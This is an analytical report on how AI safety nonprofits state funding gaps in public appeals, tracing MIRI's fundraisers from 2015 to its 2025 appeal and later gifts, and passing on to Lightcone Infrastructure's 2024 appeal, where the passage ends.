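# What public fundraising appeals show about unmet funding needs in AI safety

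## How a nonprofit's public appeal states a funding gap

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and AI governance is work on laws, institutions and agreements that might serve the same purpose. Companies, universities and governments do part of this work. Much of the rest is done by nonprofits, which sell little and rely on donations from foundations and individuals. When a nonprofit expects donations to fall short of what its plans require, it sometimes publishes an appeal, usually in December, that gives its spending, its savings and the amount it hopes to raise. Comparing these appeals gives a rough picture of which work in the field is short of money.

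It is hard to tell from a single appeal how rough its estimate of the funding gap is. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once did mostly technical research and now mainly warns the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI, asked for $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it had raised 57% of that by the deadline. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. By early 2026, MIRI had raised more than two and a half times its target.

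In its appeal, MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million in hand, and its likely budget for 2026 was $8 million. It wanted two years of spending, or $16 million, in reserve, and the target was the difference. Counting only December's donations, MIRI fell $2.6 million short of the target. That shortfall was measured against a reserve that MIRI had chosen, perhaps wisely, rather than the cost of work that would otherwise stop.

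### The parts of an appeal

An appeal is a public request for donations that names a target and usually gives a budget and a deadline. The stated gap is the amount the organisation says it lacks.

Suppose the Tern Institute has eight staff and spends $1.2 million a year to carry on its present work. That is its baseline budget. On 31 December it will have $900,000 in unspent money, called its reserves. At $100,000 a month, the reserves will last nine months, so its runway is nine months. Tern would also like to hire more people and start a second project, which would raise the year's cost to $2 million. That is its expansion budget.

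Whether Tern has a funding gap depends on how much money its board wants in reserve on New Year's Day. The gap is the number of months of spending the board wants in reserve, multiplied by the monthly budget, minus the money already in the bank.

| Reserves the board wants | Gap on the baseline budget | Gap on the expansion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none ($0.3M to spare) | $0.1M |
| 12 months | $0.3M | $1.1M |
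| 24 months | $1.5M | $3.1M |

Tern has the same staff and bank balance in every cell of the table, yet it could honestly report that it needs nothing or that it is $3.1 million short. The table also leaves out money that Tern expects but does not yet have. If a foundation has given it $600,000 every June, a cautious director will count none of next June's grant, while a confident one will count all of it, and the $0.3 million gap will disappear too.

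Real organisations differ about as widely as Tern's imaginary boards. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group that works on the worst outcomes of advanced AI, asked for $400,000 and aims for twelve months of reserves, where MIRI aims for twenty-four. Forethought, also a research group, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Its baseline budget was already covered until mid-December 2026, so the money was for growth. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, started from the cost of the coming year instead. It needed about $2 million to keep going in 2026 and aimed for $3 million. Its survival threshold, the amount below which it expected to shut down, was $1.4 million.

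Some appeals add a stretch target, a higher sum for faster growth. MIRI's was $10 million. Many also carry a matching grant, which a funder pays only in proportion to what other donors give. Much of the matching money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which introduced a matching programme in its 2025 grant round. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) gives the aims as widening the spread of funders, encouraging donors who want to give more, and making grantees less dependent on SFF.

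A match reduces how much a nonprofit needs from other donors to reach its target. If a funder offers Tern $100,000 at one to one, Tern needs only $200,000 from other donors to reach a $300,000 target. If they give $60,000, the funder pays $60,000 and keeps the other $40,000. Match terms vary. SFF offered MIRI a dollar for each of the first $1.6 million that donors gave, and offered Lightcone 12.5 cents on the dollar up to $2.6 million. Modeling Cooperation, a small group that builds software for studying competition between AI developers, could get up to $26,000 at one to one, but only if it first raised $10,000.

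The deadline is also partly a choice. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets a grantee choose 31 December or the end of one of the next three quarters, and explains that an earlier date presses donors to act but leaves less time to raise the money. The tax year for American donors also ends in December. The total can still change after the deadline. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million from individuals, then raised the figure to $1.8 million after tracing cheques in the post, employers' contributions and pledges that counted towards December.

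### Two kinds of unmet demand

"Unmet demand" for AI safety funding can mean that organisations ask for money and do not get it, or that projects worth paying for go unfunded. An appeal is direct evidence of a request, and its outcome shows whether donors filled it. Concluding that worthwhile work went unfunded also requires an argument about what the work is worth and whether it would have happened anyway.

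A small grant round in 2026 gave out $1 million through grantmaking.ai, a new public database of funding opportunities. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), 581 applicants asked for money, reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received a grant. Reviewers had not endorsed most of the 548 unfilled requests, so someone who trusts their judgment would estimate that about 58 worthwhile projects (91 minus 33) were left unfunded. Someone who doesn't trust it could put the number much higher or lower.

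Funders can also want work that nobody has asked them to pay for. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the organisation knew of dozens of projects that ought to exist but for which it had received no good application, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. These projects have no staff, budget or year-end fundraising post, so a reader who knew the field only through its appeals would not learn of them.

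After its 2025 round, in which it expected to distribute $34.92 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of what it would have funded with more money. The people who drew up the list had read the applications and compared them with one another, which a nonprofit writing its own appeal cannot do. The list still reflects the judgement of one small panel.

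Reserves make a funding gap harder to interpret. If a donor gives Tern $300,000 and its runway goes from nine months to twelve, Tern may do exactly the same research that year as it would have done without the gift. But the added security lets Tern offer longer contracts, begin two-year projects, and spend less of its director's time on raising money. MIRI gives much the same reasons for its two-year rule. These benefits are real, but a single dollar total doesn't separate them from projects that would otherwise not exist.

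### Four questions for each appeal

The same four questions turn each appeal into something one can compare with the others.

- What would the money have bought? The answer may be survival, a year of present work, growth, or a larger cushion, and often some mixture that the organisation does not break down.
- Did the gap close at the deadline, later, or not at all? It closed at the deadline if gifts reached the target by the date the organisation had set, and it closed later if they reached it within the following twelve months, from any source. For appeals that ended on 31 December 2025, that window stays open until the end of 2026.
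- Who closed it? A hundred small donors, a foundation that was slow to decide and one rich supporter all produce the same total. They suggest quite different things about whether the money will be there next year.
- What happened if it stayed open? This is the nearest thing to a test of the need an organisation claimed. If a group warned that it would close, missed its threshold and carried on, then it either found money elsewhere or could live on less than it thought.

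### The main funders

Working out who closed a funding gap requires distinguishing institutional funders from individual donors. An institutional funder is a foundation or fund whose staff or recommenders assess grants.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, and said it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. MIRI's whole fundraising target would have been under 2% of the 2025 figure.

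SFF is considerably smaller. Its part-time recommenders allocate money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Manifund puts SFF's total at $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder.

Several smaller funds also make grants. Some of them use regranting, in which a fund gives people it trusts a budget to grant on their own judgement. At Manifund, a platform where applicants post their proposals publicly, thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a common source of grants to individual researchers, closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

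Individual donors give anywhere from fifty dollars to millions. MIRI counted about 350 donors in its 2025 fundraiser, of whom around fifty gave roughly $5,000 or more.

Moskovitz gives both through institutions and as an individual, so the two kinds of funding are less distinct than they look. His and Tuna's foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, he put $29 million into SFF's main 2026 round, and he gave MIRI $10 million under his own name. If Coefficient Giving leaves a gap open, money from the same fortune may therefore fill it by another route. Someone else would have made the decision, but the base of support would be hardly any broader.

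### Which organisations appeal at all

Organisations whose institutional funders cover their plans seldom need to ask the public for money. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research and settles large renewals directly with the grantee. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. A group with such a grant has little to gain from publishing a shortfall, and an appeal would take staff time and invite awkward questions about its savings.

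The organisations that make public appeals are self-selected. Some want to grow faster than their funders will pay for, some want a wider set of donors even though a large funder likes their work, and some have lost a funder. Lightcone says that many institutions that used to support it have stopped or cut back because of political or institutional constraints, though they still think it cost-effective. This is Lightcone's account of their reasons, and an organisation in its position would be likely to give such an account.

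It is disputed whether donors should read an open funding gap as a bad sign. Drawing on his three turns as an SFF recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the best opportunities that are easy to assess have probably been funded already, leaving those that others passed over. He makes an exception for donors who know why the others passed, for instance because those funders had never heard of the project. He also thinks donors do harm by giving only to projects that would otherwise end, because this rewards organisations for putting their most important work at risk and punishes those that protect it. If he is right, some of the alarm in appeals is a response to what donors want to hear.

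Some badly underfunded projects never publish an appeal, and neither do some well-funded ones. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) says that most funding opportunities sit in private emails and chat channels, and that an outsider can't tell a fully funded project from one that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. A researcher who runs out of money and takes a job elsewhere may never have written an appeal. The sum of the published gaps is therefore not the field's total shortfall. It isn't a reliable lower bound either, because some appeals include money for reserves and growth that the organisation could do without.

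An organisation can also stop making public appeals for years while its work continues. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025 because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021. A search of public appeals from those years would have found no funding gap at MIRI, although it spent at least $5.4 million a year throughout.

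## MIRI's fundraisers, from 2015 to the $6 million appeal of 2025

Before those quiet years, MIRI asked the public for money at least once a year. It ran six fundraisers between the summer of 2015 and December 2019 and published the target and result of each, so the 2025 appeal can be compared with them. From 2015 to 2019, MIRI was a small research group in Berkeley working on the mathematics of building very capable AI systems that reliably do what people want.

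| Drive | Targets | Raised, including matches | Donors | Largest gift reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000, $500,000, $1.5M, $3M, $6M | $631,957 | 263 | none reported |
| December 2015 | $150,000, $450,000, $1M, $6M | $351,298 | 175 | none reported |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,316 | 247 | none reported |
| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 | $763,970 |
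| End of 2018 | $500,000, $1.2M | $951,817 | 348 | none reported |
| December 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | at least 259 | none above $100,000 |

Some of these totals differ slightly between MIRI pages, probably because staff were still processing late gifts. The appeal page for the 2016 drive lists $589,248 from 251 donors (MIRI, 2016).

The number of donors changed much less than the amount raised. In five of the six drives, the average was between $2,000 and $2,800 per donor. The exception was 2017, at about $7,000, and MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) explains why. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $763,970 near the end of the month, and another supporter, Christian Calderon, gave $367,575. Together, these gifts made up 45% of the total. Two-thirds of that year's money arrived as cryptocurrency, compared with about 6% a year later, when prices were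 much lower.

### How the early targets worked

In the summer of 2015 Soares (2015), who had just become MIRI's executive director, set five fundraising targets and described what MIRI would do at each. With $250,000 MIRI could keep its five researchers, hire up to three more and hold twelve months of spending in reserve. With $500,000 it could grow to ten researchers. At $6 million it would start a second research team to work on a different approach. Donors reached the two lowest targets. MIRI asked again that December, with a planned budget of $1.825 million. The lowest target in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015) was $150,000, for holding steady. Donors passed it but fell short of the next. Together the two drives supplied about three-quarters of the year's income, which MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) put at about $1.3 million. MIRI expected to need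 close to $2 million a year by mid-2017.

A fundraiser with five targets will almost always reach one of them. In 2016 MIRI set a single target of $750,000 and missed it by about $160,000, even though gifts in the final week nearly doubled the total. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI explained that it had replaced its usual summer and winter drives with one autumn drive, and staff suspected that many regular donors were waiting for the end of the year. If donors made up the difference in November and December, MIRI would treat their support as stable and hire accordingly; otherwise it would build a longer runway before growing. Donors had made up the difference by 22 December, and MIRI's next three drives all ran to the end of December.

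Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's research. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research agenda could do little to reduce AI risk compared with other directions. It therefore gave MIRI $500,000 and declined to recommend a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which it estimated would have closed much of that year's gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Someone who read only MIRI's appeal might have supposed that the big funders had overlooked the shortfall, when the biggest had studied MIRI closely and doubted the work.

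Open Philanthropy later softened its view of MIRI. Its next grant was $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the rate it had refused in 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*, 2017). In February 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

MIRI also kept changing how it defined its targets. In 2017 the highest of its three targets was the amount that would keep a year and a half of runway even if hiring went faster than planned. The 2018 targets no longer included reserves. MIRI (2018) set its lower target, $500,000, as the difference between what it had raised so far that year and its expected business-as-usual costs for the next. The higher target, $1.2 million, would let income keep pace with faster growth.

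Matching funds made up about 37% of the total from MIRI's 2018 fundraiser, according to *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The largest match, from a group of professional poker players and their friends, was worth $229,000. Facebook also matched donations to charities of all kinds on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, and donors used up its $7 million pool in sixteen seconds. Eleven MIRI supporters, some of whom had set alarms for the 5 a.m. start, got $40,072 of it.

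The 2019 drive fell $400,000 short of its $1 million target. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons without ranking them. Some were outside MIRI's control, such as low cryptocurrency prices and a change in American tax law. Another was MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default. Several donors had said they disagreed with it or couldn't judge what they were paying for. MIRI also noted that one to four large donors strongly affected each year's total, and that many of them gave once or irregularly, so a bad year could be due to chance.

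MIRI did not describe this as an emergency. It entered 2020 with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves and said it could pursue most of its growth plans.

### Why MIRI stopped asking

In April 2020, MIRI announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2020). Together with the remainder of an earlier grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. That implies a budget of around $7.3 million a year. The whole 2019 drive would have covered about 8% of it. Public appeals had supplied most of MIRI's income in 2015 but were a minor source by 2020, and each one took weeks of staff time.

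MIRI reported in the same announcement that it had overestimated its reserves for the 2019 appeal by $300,000. It had included an expected $600,000 grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research in this area, but the grant turned out to be $300,000.

In May 2021, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI tokens that it sold for $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and released the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. Vitalik Buterin gave another $4.4 million in Ethereum's currency. Together, the gifts came to about $20 million, roughly three years of MIRI's spending at the time.

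By then, MIRI was beginning to need less money. It started scaling back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021, after concluding that progress was too slow, and its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. In 2023 it began moving into public communication and governance research. So for part of the period without appeals, a lack of money did not limit MIRI, which had ample reserves and was losing confidence in its main line of work.

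MIRI planned a fundraiser for December 2024 but called it off. In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), Alex Vermeer wrote that MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than planned, and the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves had done well. Vermeer said MIRI wasn't in urgent need but would welcome donations as an early sign of whether donors who had funded mathematics would also fund advocacy.

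MIRI applied the same two-year rule in 2024 and found that no appeal was necessary. This is useful evidence against the suspicion that MIRI chose two years to produce a shortfall, which an organisation can always do by picking the right reserve policy.

### The $6 million gap

A year later, MIRI no longer met the rule. It had spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to have $10 million left, $6 million less than two years of its planned budget. It had held about $16 million a year earlier, so it was in effect asking donors to replace what it had drawn down.

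MIRI has used several rules over the years for how much to keep in reserve, and they give very different funding gaps for the same bank balance. The table starts from $10 million in reserves and uses three budgets: MIRI's 2025 spending, the middle of its 2026 projections and their upper end.

| Reserve rule | $7.1M a year | $8M a year | $10M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, as in 2015 | none ($2.9M to spare) | none ($2M to spare) | none (exactly covered) |
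| 18 months, as in 2017 | $0.65M | $2M | $5M |
| 24 months, as in 2024 and 2025 | $4.2M | $6M | $10M |

Under the one-year rule of 2015, MIRI would have had no gap. Under the two-year rule, the gap would have been $4.2 million if spending had stayed at its 2025 level, so about $1.8 million of the $6 million came from planning a larger budget. The planned $8 million budget included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff, which accounts for most of the increase over 2025. The bottom right-hand cell matches MIRI's stretch target of $10 million. MIRI didn't set out the calculation, but it said the higher sum would let it hire faster and try many more experiments while keeping two years of runway. Raising $10 million would give it two years of runway at a budget of $10 million a year.

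MIRI's reserves in December 2025 would last about as long as those it held six years earlier. Its $10 million would cover 1.25 years on an $8 million budget, or about 1.4 years at 2025 spending. MIRI began 2020 with enough for 1.2 to 1.4 years and was content to proceed with most of its plans.

MIRI did need the money. Its reserves had fallen by about $6 million over 2025 while it spent $7.1 million, so new gifts and investment returns brought in only about $1 million. These are rounded projections, and the true income could be some way off, but MIRI was still spending several million dollars a year more than it took in. Without new donations, it would have run out of money around the spring of 2027. Under the 2018 definition, which compared a year's income with the next year's costs, the gap would have been $6 million or $7 million.

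A cautious reserve also made more sense in 2025 than in 2015. MIRI hadn't run a fundraiser for six years and had changed its work in the meantime, so its support was very hard to predict. It had said in 2016 that less predictable support would call for a bigger runway.

MIRI was less specific about how it would spend the money than it had been under Soares in 2015. The $6 million would put it in a good financial position for 2026 and 2027, with modest room to grow. The communications team had about seven full-time staff, and MIRI wanted to add people to follow AI news and the public reaction to it, measure which arguments work, and maintain relations with allied groups. It didn't know whether it would hire one or two people for communications or many more, partly because that depended on how much the fundraiser brought in. For governance, it wanted researchers, writers and people with policy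 experience who could turn general plans for halting the development of superintelligence into proposals a legislator could use.

The projected budget was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance, and MIRI described its remaining technical alignment research as a small amount of work.

### Objections during the drive

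Early donations were low. Partway through the drive, one prospective donor noticed that the counter stood at $547,024, half of it matching money, so donors had given only about $273,000. Another reader projected from the trend that donations would reach $368,000 by the end of December, which would have left more than $1.2 million of the match unclaimed. Readers wondered why MIRI wasn't promoting the appeal harder, and one speculated that MIRI had wealthy supporters ready to step in.

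Donors went on to give almost five times that projection. Donations had also risen late in earlier MIRI drives, and extrapolating linearly from the first weeks of a December appeal gives a poor forecast. After the drive, MIRI attributed what weakness there was to low cryptocurrency prices during much of the last quarter of 2025, which may have kept some of its traditional donors away.

One reader raised a more substantial objection about what donors were allowed to know, and asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The reader understood that MIRI had kept much of its research secret because publishing it might speed up dangerous AI, but thought this was a reasonable basis for asking a few rich supporters for money and a poor one for asking the public. The reader said that even for secret projects, MIRI could report the hours spent, the kind of project and whether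 it was still running.

A MIRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the list was missing because MIRI tries many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, and doesn't want to justify every one in detail. The employee denied that secrecy was the reason and said MIRI publishes some outputs and some budgets in some years. In the employee's view, donors who would rather pay for a specific, known product would be right to give less to MIRI.

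The reader replied that other nonprofits with changeable programmes still manage to account for their past projects, and asked which of MIRI's had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and what each had cost. The employee called the early work on the theory of agents a clear success, along with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestselling 2025 book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, but described a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. The employee gave no cost for any of these projects and said that an outsider couldn't learn much about future projects from past ones.

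That candid answer is awkward for MIRI because the failed effort coincided with its highest annual spending and some of its largest gifts. Its funding gap had closed, but by this employee's account the main project of those years came to nothing. The employee may be right that it was a sensible risk, but without costs and results for other projects, donors cannot tell how often MIRI's risks succeed.

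Donors had made similar complaints in 2019, and in 2024 a reader remarked that the end-of-year update contained barely any details of what MIRI had done. A member of the communications team agreed that it was light on detail and said it would be reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal. In 2015, by contrast, one commenter sent $89 as a reward for MIRI's openness about its spending. That year's winter appeal listed separate costs for salaries, rent and research workshops, for a budget of under $2 million. A footnote in the 2025 appeal divided an $8 million budget into staff and other costs for each of the three departments. That is more detail than many nonprofits offer, but it covers plans for the coming year and not what past spending achieved.

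After two decades of mostly technical research, MIRI wanted money to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and some readers objected to the change. One critic argued that a group seeking this much influence over national and international policy should expect severe scrutiny. The critic doubted that Yudkowsky understood deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, well enough to make the case, and asked why MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same when the technology had changed so much.

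The employee answered that the argument had always depended on how capable a system is and how hard it is to set its goals precisely, not on how engineers build it. Training a system instead of designing it piece by piece, the employee said, makes its goals harder to set. The employee added that several leading scientists who disagree with Yudkowsky on other points think he is worth listening to. Another reader thought the employee was defending a weaker claim than the one MIRI makes to the public, which is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Someone could believe that such systems are hard to make safe, the reader argued, without believing that. The employee saw no conflict between the two positions.

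Part of the critic's case rested on a memory of what Yudkowsky had written on Facebook around 2016, and the critic later added a note calling that memory unreliable. The wider disagreement doesn't depend on that memory, and it matters more to a donor than the arithmetic about MIRI's reserves, since someone who thinks MIRI's message is wrong has no reason to fill its funding gap, even if the gap is real.

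### What came in by the deadline

By the deadline, MIRI had raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, enough to secure the full $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The donations were about 41% of the $4.4 million the plan required from donors.

Of this, MIRI received $514,853 before Christmas Day and $1,287,584 (71%) from then until the end of the year. Donors gave $582,427, almost a third of the total, on 31 December alone. Had the drive ended a day earlier, donors would have given about $1.22 million, the match would have added the same amount, and MIRI would have had $2.44 million instead of $3.4 million.

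MIRI's first count in January, just over $1.6 million, left out the late cheques and pledges, as well as grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts where donors set money aside and later recommend gifts to charities. Some of the missing money reached MIRI in the first three months of 2026. MIRI added it to December because it records income in the period to which it belongs, whenever the cash arrives.

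The retrospective also gives two different totals. The progress bar shows $3,402,437, the sum of the donations and the match, while the text gives $3,409,437. The $7,000 difference looks like a typing error, and either figure is about 57% of the target.

MIRI estimates that 155 returning donors supplied 62% of the donated money, about $1.1 million or $7,200 each, and that 195 new donors gave the remaining 38%, about $3,500 each. The counts are approximate because MIRI treats all its anonymous donors as one person. These figures help answer the question MIRI asked in 2024. Returning donors alone gave more to the new programme than all donors gave in either the 2018 or the 2019 drive, even counting those years' matching funds. The new donors may have come because of the book or general alarm about AI, but MIRI didn't report why they gave.

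MIRI called the result its largest fundraiser ever. Whether that is right depends on the match.

| | December 2017 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Given by donors | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |
| Main matching grant | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Total | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised about $900,000 more than its 2017 fundraiser if matches are included, but about $400,000 less if only donors' gifts are counted. Adjusting for eight years of inflation would widen that second gap. The claim is fair by MIRI's usual way of counting, which has always included matches, but it overstates public support because one fund supplied nearly half of the 2025 total.

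The 2025 money was more evenly spread, however. In 2017, donors other than Buterin and Calderon gave MIRI about $1.07 million. MIRI reported no gift on the scale of theirs in December 2025, when about fifty people gave roughly $5,000 or more. The same sum is more useful to an organisation planning for the next year if it comes from many donors than if it comes from one person who may not give again.

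### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January a donor approached it and offered $2.9 million to complete the target. The final shortfall was $2.6 million, but the offer may have been larger because the January count left MIRI about $2.8 million short. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI named him as the donor but didn't say whether the money came from his own fortune or from his foundation, Good Ventures. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts his fortune at about $11 billion and the foundation's assets at about $10 billion.

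By this report's definition, one anonymous donor closed MIRI's funding gap within weeks after the deadline, giving 60% more than the 350 December donors combined. Including Moskovitz's gift, MIRI had received about $16.3 million, of which 61% came from Moskovitz, 18% from the anonymous donor, 10% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 11% from everyone else.

The funding also came so quickly that nobody learned what MIRI would have done without it. MIRI never said that it would close or cut staff if it missed the target. By its own figures, it could have paid for all of 2026 from reserves, so a lasting shortfall would probably have meant slower hiring and a chief executive who spent more time with donors.

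After the gifts, MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding $16.3 million to the $10 million it had expected to hold gives $26.3 million, about 2.6 times that amount. If it spent $8 million a year, that would last more than three years, well past its two-year rule.

### What MIRI did next

MIRI said the gifts would make it more confident about hiring but gave no number, so it is hard to tell how much of the money has gone to new staff. Before these gifts, on 16 December 2025, with two weeks of the drive left, its governance team advertised an eight-week research fellowship for 2026. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) lists finding full-time staff as one of the fellowship's main goals.

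The clearest new project is AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis that MIRI launched in 2026. MIRI describes it as an experiment by its writers and analysts. Its work resembles the first job on the appeal's list of communications hires, which was to follow AI developments and the public response to them. MIRI has also given away 1,000 electronic copies of the book and published a memo on the Chinese government's statements about international AI governance. None of these projects looks expensive beside a $10 million gift, and MIRI might have done them all anyway.

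The evidence that MIRI's advocacy found an audience is better, but the timing makes it hard to credit the new money. In the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, members of Congress began seeking out Soares. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Soares's account of a meeting planned with one representative, at which about six came through with urgent questions. Mowshowitz also credits the book with persuading Representative Greg Casar that AI could threaten human survival. MIRI had paid for the book before the drive began, using its reserves to let staff work on a long project before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Appeals usually promise that new donations will make such work possible.

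By early November 2026 MIRI had listed no new appeal among its updates, but it may still publish one, since in 2018 it waited until 26 November. Under the two-year rule, it probably won't need to ask unless it has grown quickly. If MIRI spends $8 million in 2026 and plans to spend the same each year after, it will end the year with about $18 million and need $16 million, even if no other money comes in. If it has expanded to $10 million a year, it will have about $16 million and need $20 million. It could then announce a gap of almost $4 million, less than a year after receiving the largest gift in the series apart from the 2021 cryptocurrency donation.

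## Lightcone Infrastructure's $3 million appeal of 2024

Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank when it launched its appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation, wrote that it needed about $3 million for the next twelve months. A few weeks later, MIRI called off its December 2024 fundraiser because it expected to end the year with $16 million.

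### A venue and two websites

Lightcone's main website is LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public discussion of AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, it was nearly inactive by 2016, and Habryka rebuilt it in 2017. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a section of LessWrong for technical research. The sites earn almost nothing. Habryka estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, from 20 million page views at $2 per thousand, while LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year to run.

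Lighthaven, by contrast, has paying customers, who rent it for conferences and research programmes. Lightcone bought the former hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and renovated it. Jaan Tallinn provided the mortgage, which stands at about $20 million and costs $1 million a year in interest. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which Lightcone applies for grants.

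Habryka had expected the venue to make a large loss each year and had budgeted for donors to cover it. The table compares his forecasts with the results, and the 2025 result comes from the accounts in Lightcone Infrastructure's next appeal.

| Lighthaven | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Mortgage interest | $1M | $1M | $1M | $1M |
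| Revenue | $1M | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | none | $0.4M |

Revenue exceeded the forecast in both years, and costs rose by at least as much. In 2025 the venue took in $600,000 more than Habryka had predicted and spent $1 million more. Some of the extra spending may reflect different bookkeeping, because the 2024 budget listed Lightcone's general staff separately and Lightcone may have charged some of their time to the venue in the 2025 accounts. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a donation page for the next drive, puts the venue's use of donations at around $500,000 instead of $400,000.

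### What the $3 million was for

Lightcone had shrunk from about $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX disappeared when FTX collapsed, and the bankruptcy estate sued to recover the fund's grants. Open Philanthropy was also withdrawing. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years, $370,000 of it as an "exit grant". Individual donors kept Lightcone running through 2023, including Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each.

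When a reader asked where the money would go, Habryka posted a budget for the coming year.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1.4M |
| Lighthaven running costs | $1.6M |
| Lighthaven mortgage interest | $1M |
| Web hosting and software | $0.12M |
| Specialist software and accounting staff | $0.33M |
| Expected Lighthaven income | −$2.55M |
| Annual shortfall | $1.9M |

An extra $1 million interest payment brought the shortfall to $2.9 million. Habryka includes this payment in the venue's actual costs for 2024, although Lightcone hadn't yet paid it, and again in his budget for the coming year, on top of the usual annual payment. According to a footnote in the appeal, the payment came due in early November 2024, and Lightcone negotiated a delay until March 2025. It was therefore a 2024 cost that Lightcone paid in 2025, which is also how the next appeal describes it. Counting it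 in both years would overstate the venue's losses by $1 million.

The delay also explains the fundraising targets, each of which bought a few more months.

- The first $1 million would cover the late payment in March and keep Lightcone open until May.
- The second would carry it to November 2025, when the next interest payment fell due.
- The third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

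Lightcone had little room to cut spending. Habryka estimated that laying off all the specialist software staff and a third of the core team would reduce it by only about 20%. Missing a mortgage payment would mean something close to bankruptcy. His fallback was to borrow against a neighbouring building worth about $1 million, which Lightcone owned outright, but banks were wary of lending to an organisation with such an unusual structure. He told readers that arranging a loan would be quite valuable as an alternative to donating. The loan would have covered one interest payment but added a second debt.

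### The result, and the million that came later

Donors responded much better than they had to Lightcone's earlier request on Manifund, which raised $82,005 toward a goal of $1 million. The 2024 drive opened with a gift of $150,000, and the donor got a garden at Lighthaven named after him for at least two years. Smaller donors could get a plaque on a bench for $1,000, until Lightcone ran short of benches and doubled the price. Gifts reported in the comments ranged from $10 to $25,000.

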